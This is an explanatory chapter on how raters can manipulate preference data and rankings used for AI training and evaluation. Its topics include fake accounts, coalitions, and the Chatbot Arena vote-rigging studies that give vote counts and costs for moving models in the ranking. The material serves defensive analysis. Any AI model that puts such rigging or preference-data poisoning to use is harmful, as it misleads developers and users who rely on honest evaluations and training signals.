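These results assume that extra accounts cost nothing. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) found that even a small cost changes the outcome. Suppose a win is worth 1 to a voter and each extra account costs 0.01. The platform could choose the leading answer with probability 0.5 plus 0.01 for each vote by which it leads. An extra account then raises the chance of winning by 0.01, which is worth no more than the account costs. In a vote of 600 to 400, the leading answer is certain to win. Wagman and Conitzer prove that under the best rule for two alternatives, the probability of choosing the majority's favourite approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

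Wagman and Conitzer also found that the result is much weaker if people can share the cost. If 100 allies split the price of an extra account, each pays 0.0001 for the same increase in their chance of winning. A rule that resists such groups must respond far less to each vote. In Wagman and Conitzer's analysis, its probability of choosing the majority's favourite in a large population is relatively low. The platform also has to know roughly how much a win is worth, because a price of a dollar per account may deter a bored user but won't deter a company with a product to promote.

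### Extra accounts in preference data

Platforms that train models don't use rules as unresponsive as Conitzer's, so they depend on each account belonging to a different person. Suppose five honest raters report probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and someone joins with several accounts that all report 1. The table uses the lower of the two middle reports as the median when the number of reports is even.

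| Extra accounts | Their share of the reports | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 44% | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 55% | 0.77 | 1.0 |

With five accounts, the newcomer supplies half of the reports being averaged. The median stays within the range of the honest reports until the newcomer adds a sixth account, which gives them complete control over it. The median is therefore safer than the average if the platform can keep fake accounts in the minority, and worse otherwise.

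Estimating reliability from agreement makes the problem worse. Expectation-maximisation (EM) gave Ana and Ben high scores because they agreed on all ten pairs. If one person owned both accounts, that agreement would be no evidence of accuracy, because the accounts' errors wouldn't be independent. A platform that pays raters for agreeing with each other would also pay that person whenever their own accounts agreed.

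### Accuracy weights and a crowd of clones

Verified outcomes offer more protection, since copies of an inaccurate rater are all inaccurate. Hao and Duan prove a regret bound for their accuracy weights that grows with √(ln N), where N is the number of accounts. Adding 450 fake accounts to 50 honest ones raises this bound by about 26%, but more than triples the bound for the FPL-ELF lottery.

The fakes can have a lot of influence even when the bound rises only slightly. All accounts start with equal weight, so these 450 begin with 90% of the total. Suppose the platform plans for 1,000 weekly rounds, the first answer proves better 80% of the time, the honest raters know this, and the fakes always report 1. The weighted average in the first week is then 0.98 instead of 0.80. In a calculation with expected weights, the fakes keep more than half the total weight for about 730 weeks, or 14 years.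 This is compatible with the bound because the exaggeration adds only about 0.03 per week to the platform's squared error. If the fakes always reported 0, they would lose their majority after about 45 weeks.

Extra accounts also benefit raters who only want weight. Hao and Duan's proof shows that honesty maximises the expected weight of one account, but a person with two accounts can report honestly from both and have twice the influence. If pay depends on weight, they also get paid twice.

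### Starting again with a clean record

Weights in Hao and Duan's mechanism only fall. If new accounts start at the original weight of 1, a rater with a poor record can escape that record by opening a new account.

Even an accurate rater would gain by returning under a new name. Suppose five honest raters plan for 100 rounds and each loses 0.16 per round. After 50 rounds, each has a weight of about 0.38. If one of them then opens a new account with a weight of 1, that rater's share of the total weight rises from 20% to about 40%. The rule was supposed to reward a good record, but here it gives more influence to a new account with no record.

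Hao and Duan's guarantee for newcomers assumes that they start at a lower weight. This makes restarting less attractive, but it removes the advantage only for people whose current weight is at least as high as the starting weight. In Hao and Duan's simulation with five raters, the inaccurate ones ended up with almost no weight, so they would gain from restarting at any useful starting weight. A low starting weight also delays accurate newcomers, who in the earlier example could need 426 rounds to catch up. And it doesn't prevent splitting, because five new accounts that each start at a fifth of an established rater's weight together have the same weight as that rater.

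The platform could instead divide a fixed amount of weight among everyone who joins in a given week. The newcomers' total weight would then stay the same however many accounts someone opened. But fake accounts would take their share from the honest people who joined that week, and enough of them could leave those people with almost no weight.

Patient organisers can also build up good records on their accounts before misusing them. *Smoke Screener or Straight Shooter* (2017) investigated fake reviews on Dianping, a Chinese review site, by having researchers pose as fake reviewers. Stores paid organisations for favourable reviews, and leaders recruited workers on social media and handed out the tasks. Before an account could join, its owner had to write many reasonable reviews. On a platform that weights raters by accuracy, an organiser could build up an account's weight by reporting honestly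 on pairs they don't care about. This at least means that each account takes work to prepare, and the platform gets some honest reports from it first.

### Making accounts scarce

Identity checks are the most direct defence. They are fairly easy for a company that hires specialists, since it already has to know whom it is paying, but they suit ordinary users less well. Few people would show a passport to choose between two replies, and those who refused might hold different opinions from those who agreed. A check also ties a person's name to a record of their views on contested questions, so the platform has to protect that record.

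Limiting each account's influence can encourage raters to split their comparisons across several accounts. Suppose a platform gives an account with c comparisons a total weight of √c to keep its busiest raters from dominating. A rater who submits 100 comparisons from one account gets a weight of 10, but one who submits 25 from each of four accounts gets 20. The limit works only if new accounts are expensive or hard to obtain.

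Tournesol, a public platform on which volunteers compare videos, tries to make accounts scarce through personal recommendations. Lê Nguyên Hoang, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and colleagues created it to collect human judgements about which content deserves recommending. *Tournesol* (2021) describes how the process works:

1. A user confirms an email address, and the account receives a certain amount of vouching power.
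2. Any account can vouch for another. By doing so, its owner declares that a human uses the other account and has no other account on the platform.
3. The platform adds up the vouches for each account, weighted by the vouching power behind them.
4. An account that receives enough becomes certified.

The declaration in the second step is the part that addresses false names. A test that only checks whether a human is present would certify all of one person's accounts, but an acquaintance may know that the person already has an account.

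The scheme is only as reliable as its first step, because fake accounts with vouching power can support each other. One remedy is to make trust shrink as it passes from person to person. Suppose a trusted user has one unit of trust, and no account can pass on more than half of what it holds. If that user carelessly vouches for fakes, they receive at most half a unit from that user. However many fakes there are, and however they vouch for one another, their combined trust can't exceed one unit. (This is an illustration, not Tournesol's formula.) In 2021, the platform's developers were still looking for a vouching system that would be reliable, work at a large scale and tolerate malicious participants.

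Vouching favours people who already know other users. If a platform's first users are academics, other academics will be easier to certify than lorry drivers, even though the drivers' opinions on road charges may be the ones the platform lacks. The developer then has fewer fake raters but a less representative sample of real ones.

Tournesol also records how long people take to respond and how they move the rating sliders. Its developers intended these data to help identify thoughtful ratings. The data might also reveal automated accounts, but they can't show that two careful sets of ratings came from the same person.

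### Rigged votes on chatbot leaderboards

The most detailed estimates of how many false votes someone would need to change a ranking come from studies of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes and publishes the resulting ranking. In 2025, two research teams studied the site's vulnerability by running simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, without affecting the real leaderboard.

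Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated an attacker who recognises one model's answers 95% of the time and votes only when that model seems to be present. Among the top five models, moving a model one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, but pushing the third-ranked model down to fourth took 3,125, and raising the fifth to first took 3,127. Near the bottom of the ranking, where models had fewer votes, raising a model four places took only 381.

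The attacker also has to go through many pairs that don't include the chosen model. Raising the fifth-ranked model to first place took about 206,000 interactions with the site, which gives the platform far more activity to detect than the votes alone.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that an attacker can also raise a model's ranking by voting on pairs that don't include it. Because Bradley–Terry scores depend on each other, a vote between two rivals can change a third model's position, much as A's supporters helped A by choosing C over B. In the main simulation, 20,000 false votes, a little over 1% of the total, raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included it. The model still rose five or six places when it never appeared in a new pair. Min and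 colleagues say hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking.

Both teams tested defences. Huang, Nasr and colleagues add up an attacker's costs as

total cost = number of accounts × price per account + number of actions × price per action + cost of learning to recognise the model

They put the last item at $440. With no defences, it is almost the whole cost, since one account can perform every action. A limit of 100 actions per account would force someone who needs 206,000 actions to obtain 2,060 accounts. If the site refused to count repeated prompts, they estimate that each action would cost about $2.20, for a total of roughly $450,000. Refusing repeated prompts would be less effective when a model's answers are easy to recognise whatever the prompt.

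Each defence has a drawback for honest users. People may behave differently once they have to log in. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest the median user's activity as one possible limit per account, but that would restrict about half of the honest users. They also tested for users whose votes differed statistically from those of ordinary visitors. The test caught crude attackers but missed those who used the public ranking to imitate normal voting. Publishing a slightly falsified ranking made the imitators easier to catch, but it misinforms everyone who reads it.

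Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradicted a strong expectation. If past votes implied that one model should win more than 70% of the time, the site ignored any vote for the other. The attack still gained six or seven places. This filter has the same fault as trimming. If a model truly wins 75% of its comparisons with a rival, the filter removes the other 25%, so the model appears to win every time.

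Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and Huang, Nasr and colleagues report that the site was adding logins and more bot checks. At the time, its operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

*Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026), a follow-up on image generators, reached similar conclusions. It reports about 85% accuracy in identifying which of 22 models made an image, for around $5.40 per image. It calls this cost low, but 1,000 votes at that price would cost $5,400. It also concludes that logins, rate limits and bot checks make manipulation more expensive but don't prevent it.

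All three studies concern rankings, and none involved training a model on the false votes, so their numbers don't carry over directly to preference training. A leaderboard attacker has to identify hidden models and outweigh more than a million existing votes, while a rater who wants a model to oppose driving charges has no models to identify and may face a much smaller pool of comparisons on that subject. But a company that hires its raters can control who joins, which a public website can't.

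Even perfect identity checks would not be enough. Huang, Nasr and colleagues consider it almost impossible to stop an attacker with enough money, who could hire many real people to vote from their own accounts.

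## Coalitions of raters

Raters with one account each can still act together. They may belong to the same campaign, take money from the same company, or share tips on a forum for crowd workers. Even under a strategyproof rule, they may gain by coordinating their lies.

Economists distinguish two degrees of protection against raters who misreport together. A rule is weakly group strategyproof if no set of raters can misreport so that every member gains. It is strongly group strategyproof if no set can misreport so that at least one member gains and none loses. For example, suppose a rule always picks the answer Dana names. Dana likes answers A and B equally, while Eli prefers B. Dana can name B to help Eli without losing anything herself, so the rule is only weakly group strategyproof.

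### Why the median works on a line

When answers differ only in slant, the median's resistance to groups, which Hao and Duan trace back to Moulin, holds even in the strong form. A coalition can move the median to the right only if a member whose favourite is at or to the left of the median reports a point to the right of it. That member then ends up further from their favourite. With favourites at −1, 0.2 and 1, for instance, the rater at 1 needs help from one of the other two, and either would lose by giving it.

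This assumes that members can't pay each other. If the rater at 1 cares enough about slant, they could pay the rater at 0.2 to report 1.

### Trading votes

When the median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues amounts to a majority vote on each feature, raters who are outvoted on different features can trade votes.

Suppose the model either promotes (+1) or discourages (−1) each of two projects, cycle lanes and bus lanes. Rater 1 has parameters (3, −1), so they strongly favour cycle lanes and mildly oppose bus lanes. Rater 2 has parameters (−1, 3), and rater 3 strongly opposes both projects. If all three are honest, the median is −1 on both issues and the model discourages both. Raters 1 and 2 can make the model promote both if each pretends to support the other's project.

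| Rater | True parameters | All honest: (−1, −1) | 1 and 2 trade: (+1, +1) | 1 breaks the deal: (+1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| 3 | (−5, −5) | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | −6 | 0 |

The trade raises each trader's reward from −2 to 2, but total reward falls from 6 to −6. Neither trader could have gained alone. If only rater 1 lied, the model would promote bus lanes and discourage cycle lanes, and rater 1's reward would drop to −4.

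The last column shows that once rater 2 has voted for cycle lanes, rater 1 does better by going back on the promise to support bus lanes. Voting honestly is still each rater's best choice whatever the other does, so in a single round the raters need to trust each other to keep the deal.

In online training, they can rely on retaliation instead, because each rater can tell from the week's model whether the other kept the promise. A rater who breaks the deal gains two points that week but loses four in every later week if the other rater then ends the trade. Keeping the deal is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is always above one in three.

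### When a trade helps everyone

Vote trading can increase total reward. Suppose there are three raters and three issues, and each rater wants +1 on their own issue with a strength of 3 and −1 on the other two with a strength of 1. If they report honestly, the model takes −1 on every issue, because two of the three raters prefer −1 on each. Each rater then gets −3 + 1 + 1 = −1. If they all agree to report +1 on every issue, the model takes +1 on all three and each rater gets 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

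According to Stanford's chapter, voting issue by issue isn't usually Pareto efficient: everyone may prefer some other outcome to the one it produces. A majority vote doesn't record how strongly people feel, and trading votes restores some of that information.

But instead of making the trade that helps everyone, two of the raters could support only each other's projects and keep opposing the third rater's. They would get 3 each instead of 1, while the third rater would get −5. That rater could then offer one of the pair a new deal. No agreement is secure, and the result may depend on which raters happen to be in touch.

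A ban on all coordination would be hard to justify. Members of a cycling club who all click on pro-cycling answers aren't misreporting if they prefer those answers, even if the club asked them to take part. Raters who discuss a pair of answers and change their minds aren't misreporting either. The three-issue trade involves false reports, but it leaves everyone better off. The trade over cycle and bus lanes is easier to call manipulation, because the traders gain 4 points each and rater 3 loses 20. A platform can't make this distinction from clicks alone, because they don't show how much anyone outside the coalition has lost.

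### What it costs to stop every coalition

A designer who wants to rule out all profitable coalitions has few options. *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* (Tang, Yu and Zhao, 2018) models people who each want the outcome as close as possible to their favourite point in a space of two or more dimensions. It shows that if a deterministic rule chooses a point whenever everyone reports it, and is even weakly group strategyproof, the rule must be a dictatorship. With n people, the total distance from their favourite points can then be n − 1 times the minimum.

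Randomizing the rule helps only a little. If the result must also shift whenever all the reports shift together, it must always lie on the line between two fixed people's reports. The worst-case total distance still grows in proportion to n.

A rule can resist coalitions only if no other outcome is better for everyone, because otherwise all the raters could report that outcome and get it. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives a case where the coordinate-wise median fails this condition. Three people each want to put a whole budget into a different project, so their favourites are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median in each dimension is 0, so nothing is funded, and this outcome is at a distance of 1 from every favourite. If all three reported an equal split, they would get it, and each would be only 0.82 away from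 their favourite.

### The geometric median

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, would choose the equal split without any collusion. It is as if each rater pulled on the result with the same force, whatever their distance from it, until the forces balanced. A rater who exaggerates by moving their report directly away from the geometric median therefore doesn't change the result, as *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) notes.

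El-Mhamdi and colleagues restate an older proof that no colluding minority can move the geometric median wherever it likes. But the coordinate-wise median also resists minorities in this way, and the geometric median loses exact strategyproofness because a rater can gain by changing the direction of their pull. In one example with three raters, an honest rater ends up almost 1.15 times as far from their favourite outcome as if they had lied. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this ratio can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

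They do find a limit for large crowds whose reports come independently from a smooth distribution. It depends on how unevenly the raters disagree. If they are spread out mainly along one line, the total distance rises slowly along that line and steeply across it. Let Λ be the ratio between the steepest and shallowest of these curvatures. The limit is then

honest distance / distance after lying ≤ (1 + Λ) / (2√Λ)

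plus a margin that vanishes as the crowd grows. (El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this formula for the limit in two dimensions, and a standard matrix inequality extends it to more.) The limit is 1 if the raters disagree equally in every direction, 1.25 if Λ is 4, and about 5 if Λ is 100.

Even a fivefold gain may be tiny in absolute terms. One rater in a large crowd can move the result only slightly, so a large ratio is possible only for someone whose favourite is already very close to the result. A coalition can move the result further. El-Mhamdi and colleagues simulated 5,000 allies with a shared target and 1% of the voting power, and found that their gain grew as the distribution became more lopsided.

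They also warn of a vicious cycle. Raters gain by reporting points closer to the line of greatest disagreement, which makes the reports more lopsided and gives the next rater more incentive to do the same. Weakening the pulls along that line would help, but they leave open how to calculate the right adjustment. They conclude that the coordinate-wise median discourages lying better overall.

The geometric median wouldn't prevent the trade over cycle and bus lanes either. If all three raters reported truthfully, the geometric median would be about (−0.15, −0.15), and the model would discourage both kinds of lane. If raters 1 and 2 both reported (3, 3), they would form a majority at a single point, so the geometric median would be (3, 3).

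### Collusion when no outcome can settle the question

Raters who care about pay can also collude, especially on questions like driving charges, where no later event shows who was right. Peer prediction schemes set pay for such questions by scoring each rater's report against other raters' reports. The simplest scheme pays for agreement, so it rewards raters who always click on the first answer.

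Later schemes subtract the agreement that would occur anyway. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed paying raters when they agree on the same question and charging them when their answers to different questions agree. Raters who all give the same answer to every question then earn nothing, but the scheme assumes that the questions are interchangeable. Comparisons aren't, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C.

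Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, turn this connection into a payment rule. Suppose Farah compares A with B, Gus compares C with B, and Hana compares C with A. Record each choice as 1 for the answer named first and −1 for the other. Farah's payment is

(Farah's choice × Gus's choice) − (Farah's choice × Hana's choice)

If Farah finds A better than B, she has some evidence that A is strong and B is weak, so C should have a better chance of beating B than of beating A. Suppose she puts those chances at 60% and 40%. Her expected payment is then 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 if she chooses A, and −0.4 if she chooses B. But if all three raters always choose the answer named first, the two products are equal and she gets nothing. Random clicking also earns nothing on average.

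Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is each rater's best strategy if the others are honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more, though one, in which everyone reports the opposite of what they think, pays the same. They don't rule out better-paid arrangements in which raters play different roles, but consider these unlikely because of the complex coordination required.

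The proof covers only reports that depend on the rater's own opinion of the pair, so it also excludes a simpler kind of collusion. Raters could agree to always choose the longer answer, which they can do without reading the answers. If the lengths of A, B and C are in random order, each rater would earn 0.67 on average, compared with about 0.24 for honest raters who identify the better answer 80% of the time.

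Chen and colleagues tested their payment rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people, whom they selected partly for similar tastes. Over 75% of these people would have received a positive payment for their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Nobody ranked the sushi under this rule, so the test can't show whether people would try to collude.

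The theory also assumes that raters have similar preferences, which Chen and colleagues say may fail for political opinions. If Farah supports driving charges and the platform pays her according to the choices of two people who oppose them, she may earn more by lying. The payments also don't restrain raters who want to steer the outcome, because the model assumes that people care only about money.

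Stanford's chapter describes a broader approach by Kong and Schoenebeck, which pays raters according to the mutual information between their reports, a measure of how much one report helps to predict another. This measure is zero when a rater always gives the same answer. However, the platform needs enough data to estimate how reports are related. According to the chapter, simpler checks, such as questions with known answers, are often more practical for preference data.

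### Agreement across camps

Another defence is to give little credit for agreement between people who usually agree. The best-known example is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Users write short notes under misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). According to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), Meta uses the same core method, and TikTok and Google have similar systems.

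The core of the algorithm predicts each rating as

average rating level + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The Community Notes algorithm estimates each note's score and slant and each rater's viewpoint together from past ratings, by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty on scores is five times the penalty on viewpoints and slants, so the algorithm attributes support for a note to shared politics where it can. X shows a note publicly only if its score exceeds about 0.4. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the note's estimated slant must also be less than 0.5 in either direction.

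If the raters' viewpoints are known, estimating a note's score is like drawing a line through a graph of ratings against viewpoints and reading off its height in the middle. If ten raters with a viewpoint of 0.5 find a note helpful and ten with a viewpoint of −0.5 don't, the line rises from 0 to 1, passing 0.5 in the middle. Subtracting 0.17, the average rating level on X, leaves a score of 0.33, which is too low. (This ignores the penalties and differences in leniency.) If 100 more supporters join from the same camp, the share who find the note helpful rises from 50% to 92%, but the line stays where it is. If both camps approved, the score would be 0.83.

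A developer could score answers to political questions in the same way, and a balanced overview of driving charges might then score higher than each camp's favourite answer. But the rule often leaves notes undecided. Of the 1.85 million notes in the data that Selvam and colleagues used, 7.9% had the status "helpful" and 88.1% still needed more ratings. A developer who trained only on answers that both camps supported might have little data.

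### Evidence on manipulating Community Notes

The defence also depends on estimating viewpoints correctly. The algorithm infers them from past ratings, so a coordinated group can make its members appear to come from different camps. Selvam and colleagues, of Stanford and X, studied this weakness in simulations on X's public data. Among recent notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% over the threshold. The figure was 7.0% when they limited the group to the range of viewpoints their simulated accounts had achieved. No note with a score low enough to count as "not helpful" could be promoted with so few ratings.

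They also proved that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, because a low rating from someone with an extreme viewpoint can tilt the line so that it is higher in the middle.

These results apply only to the core formula. X's full system also looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings, recalculates scores without the most active raters, and requires several helpful ratings from each side. A note that becomes public attracts new ratings, which may lead to its removal.

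In response to the findings, X added a check. It calculates a second score using only ratings that X requested from contributors, and blocks a note if this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings. A group can't easily influence the second score because its members don't choose which notes X asks them to rate. Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note under the core formula would cost about $30, and that randomly sampling 1% of raters would multiply this cost by about a hundred. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so independent tests of the new check would be useful. A company that assigns pairs to hired raters already has similar protection, unless the coalition makes up a large share of its workforce.

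Requiring agreement across camps also gives each camp something close to a veto. In the example with 110 supporters, ten opponents were enough to keep the note hidden. Truong and colleagues tested this kind of obstruction by running X's published code on simulated data with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. Some raters marked down helpful notes with a particular slant but otherwise rated honestly. When they made up about 20% of all raters, none of the helpful notes they targeted appeared, while notes with the opposite slant were almost unaffected. In more polarised populations, or when raters mostly judged notes from one side, as few as 5% could suppress at least 90% of the targeted notes.

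To address this problem, X's algorithm filters out raters if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the notes' final status. In the simulations, the filter worked while saboteurs were rare. Once there were enough saboteurs to change the final status of many notes, their ratings matched that status and the filter no longer removed them.

This study simulated its raters and gave each a single political dimension, as the algorithm does. Real saboteurs would also have to recruit a far larger share of the raters than the handful of accounts in the study by Selvam and colleagues. But for a narrow topic in a preference dataset, 5% of the raters may be only a few people. They may only want the model to keep its old behaviour on that topic, which they can achieve by blocking every answer that both camps could accept.

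## Personalised and pluralistic models

Campaigners have a reason to fight over answers about driving charges because everyone gets the same model. A platform could instead train a separate model for each person or each group of like-minded people. The 1/k bound on truthful rules would no longer apply, since it assumes a single shared model. Pluralistic alignment refers to attempts to serve people who want different things from AI. It also covers methods that keep one model but try to treat conflicting preferences fairly.

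### One person, one model

Suppose a platform trains each person's model only on the preferences that person reports through clicks. Training maximises the model's reward under those reported preferences, so a person who misreports gets a model optimised for preferences they don't have. Anyone who cares only about their own model therefore does best by reporting honestly.

As with the median method, exaggeration can benefit a rater when there are few clicks or when training penalises drift from the reference model. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model writes answers A and B equally often. A person whose true reward for A is 1 higher than for B gets A 73% of the time, but could get it 95% of the time by pretending the gap is 3. The reference model reflects other people's preferences, so even this "separate" model is partly shared.

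The main drawback of separate models is that each person must supply all the data for their own. Park and colleagues compare this with a system that uses everyone's data to identify a small set of useful features. Suppose a language model represents each answer with 4,096 numbers, but ten combinations of them are enough to capture people's tastes. With 1,000 people, fully separate reward models would need 4,096 parameters per person. Sharing the ten features would reduce this to about 51, including each person's share of the parameters that define the features.

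Sharing features across people doesn't remove the need for data from each person. Park and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the loss from imperfect personalisation is at least proportional to √(k/n), where k is now the number of shared features and n is the number of comparisons per person. To halve this minimum loss, each person would have to make four times as many comparisons.

### How sharing brings the incentive back

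Suppose a number from 0 to 1 describes how much detail a model gives. Five people report the level they want, and each person's model is set to the average of their own report and the mean of all five reports. One person wants 0.8, and the other four report 0.5.

If the first person reports honestly, the mean is 0.56 and their model gets 0.68. If they report 1.0 instead, the mean is 0.60 and their model gets 0.8, the value they wanted. The exaggerated report also moves the other four people's models from 0.53 to 0.55, further from the 0.5 they wanted.

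More generally, let s be the share of each model that comes from the mean of all N reports, v the level the person wants, and m the average of the others' reports. Other people's reports then have a total weight of w = s(N − 1)/N in the person's model, and the person can get exactly what they want by reporting

v + (v − m) × w / (1 − w)

In the example, w is 0.4, so the person adds two-thirds of their disagreement with the others to their true wish. If only a tenth of each model came from the mean, the best report would be about 0.83, and with no sharing it would be 0.8, the person's true wish. A person who wants what the others want on average has no reason to misreport at any level of sharing, so the people tempted to exaggerate are those with unusual tastes.

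In the example so far, the platform has no reason to share data, because the reports are exact. Suppose instead that each report contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, as an estimate from a few clicks might. The table shows the average squared error in the first person's model if we ignore the limits of the scale.

| Training and report | Average squared error |
|---|---|
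| Own data only, honest | 0.040 |
| Shared data, honest | 0.030 |
| Shared data, exaggerating by 0.2 | 0.016 |

Even an honest person with unusual tastes gains from sharing here, because other people's data average out some of the noise. The exaggerator keeps this benefit and cancels the pull toward the group, but the average squared error in each of the other four models rises by about a tenth.

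A platform can reduce the incentive to exaggerate by relying less on shared data as a person supplies more of their own. Newcomers would then have the strongest incentive, and they have also had the fewest chances to click.

### Distorting the shared features

In Park and colleagues' first design, a person's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the shared features. The developer fits the features and everyone's weights together, choosing the values that make all the clicks most probable, then trains a model for each person. When someone joins later, the developer reuses the features and needs only enough clicks to estimate that person's weights.

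Raters can have a reason to lie about their weights because their clicks also help determine the features, which affect everyone's model. If the features were fixed, lying would be pointless, because a rater's weights affect only their own model. Suppose four people care only about detail and a fifth cares only about humour, all with a strength of 1, and the system can use only one feature. If it chooses the feature that minimises the total squared error in people's preferences, it chooses detail, and the fifth person's model leaves out humour. If the fifth person clicks as though their taste for humour had a strength of 3, humour accounts for 9 units of squared preference and detail for only 4. The system then chooses humour, and the other four people's models leave out detail.

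This simplified example breaks one of Park and colleagues' assumptions, that the shared features can express everyone's true preferences. If that assumption holds and data are unlimited, people who report honestly get the reward models they want, so they have no reason to distort the features. The risk arises when the feature set is too small or there are too few comparisons to fit it well. Capping the strength of preference anyone can report also helps, because the lie about humour requires reporting a strength above 2.

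Park and colleagues tested their designs on summaries of Reddit posts, using real comparisons by the five workers who had judged the most pairs, with 5,373 from each worker for training. With Llama 3, personalised reward models and a version with two groups of workers both predicted the workers' choices significantly better than a single pooled model. Both retrained part of the language model. Personalisation that trained only an added final layer did worse. The workers' tastes differed enough to make personalisation useful, but few ordinary users would judge 5,000 pairs, and the experiment did not cover strategic behaviour.

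### Choosing a cluster and moving its centre

Park and colleagues also propose dividing people into clusters, because a separate language model for each person may be impractical. The developer looks for a fixed number of reward functions, assigns each person to the one that best explains their clicks, and trains one model per cluster. More clusters fit individual tastes better but leave less data for each model.

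People in the same cluster still share a model, so they can exaggerate to move its centre. Suppose six people's favourite slants on driving charges are −1, −0.8, −0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A simple method that groups nearby reports and takes each group's mean would give two clusters, centred at −0.8 and 0.4. The person at 0.6 can report 1.2 without changing anyone's cluster, which moves the second centre to 0.6. The person at 0.2 is then twice as far from their model as before.

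A person can also lie to get into a different cluster. Suppose ten people want a slant of −1, one wants 1.4, and Ines wants 0. The platform forms the two clusters that minimise the total squared distance between reports and centres. If Ines is honest, she joins the ten, and her model's slant is −0.91. If she reports 0.05, the platform puts her with the person who wants 1.4, and her model's slant is 0.725, which is closer to what she wants. She gains because she makes up half of the new cluster, compared with an eleventh of the old one. The person who wants 1.4 is worse off because they no longer have a model to themselves.

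This lie is tiny, but Ines has to know roughly where the boundary is to tell it. The boundary would be easier to find if the platform published its clusters or let people try several models before rating. If people could choose a cluster directly, they would not need to fake preferences to join one, but members could still exaggerate to move its centre.

### Pooling probabilities and charging for influence

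Park and colleagues analyse strategic raters only in their third design, which returns to one model for everybody. Each rater reports a probability for every possible answer, based on how much they like it. The platform pools these reports into a single set of probabilities, which it uses to decide which answer counts as preferred in training.

One pooling rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the paper's example, one rater honestly gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, while all the others give A 20% and B 80%. The lowest figures are 20% for A and 40% for B, so the pooled probability of A is one third. If the first rater instead reports about 87% for A and 13% for B, the pooled probability of A becomes exactly 60%, which is that rater's honest view. The number of other raters makes no difference, because the rule uses only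 the lowest figure for each answer.

To prevent such lies, Park and colleagues charge each rater for the harm their report does to others, as Sun and colleagues did for fine-tuning. Here the charge is the amount by which the report increases the others' total distance from the pooled opinion.

For example, suppose the platform pools opinions by taking a geometric mean and measures distance by KL divergence. Four raters assign A a probability of 20%, and a fifth assigns it 60%. With honest reports, the pooled probability is 26%, which is a distance of 0.23 from the fifth rater's opinion, and the fifth rater pays about 0.05. To raise the pooled probability to 60%, this rater would have to report 99.95%, which would reduce the distance to zero but increase the payment to 1.53.

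Park and colleagues prove that if raters want to minimise the sum of the distance and the charge, this makes honesty their best strategy whatever the others report. They suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax, or an AI company could deduct it from raters' pay. But the proof assumes that raters want the pooled opinion to be close to their own, and some may care about the tuned model instead. For instance, if tuning moves the model only part of the way toward the pooled probabilities, a rater could want those probabilities to be more extreme than their own opinion.

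### Feigned dissatisfaction

Some pluralistic methods keep one model but try to ensure nobody does too badly. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a maximin rule, which chooses the model that gives the worst-off rater the highest possible reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that it isn't strategyproof by reusing the answers from the first two-rater example, where answer A has 0.5 each of detail and humour and answer B has 0.75 of detail and no humour.

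Rater 1 again cares only about detail, with parameters (1, 0), but rater 2 now values both features, with parameters (1/2, 1/2). If both are honest, A gives each of them a reward of 0.5. B gives rater 1 a reward of 0.75 and rater 2 a reward of 0.375. The lowest reward is higher under A, so the rule picks A.

Rater 1 then claims to dislike humour and reports (1, −1). A now appears to give this rater a reward of 0. The lowest apparent reward is therefore 0 under A and 0.375 under B, so the rule picks B. Rater 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while rater 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

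The example assumes that the model always gives the same answer. If it could mix A and B at random, the rule would use B only 57% of the time after this lie, because rater 1 would appear better off than rater 2 whenever the model gave B. Rater 1 could avoid this by halving the reported parameters to (0.5, −0.5). B would then appear to give each rater 0.375, and the rule would use it every time.

A rater who reports smaller rewards has more influence under maximin, because the rater who seems worst off decides the outcome, but would have less under a rule that adds up rewards. Under maximin, a rater gains control by appearing to get little from every answer and least from the ones they want to block.

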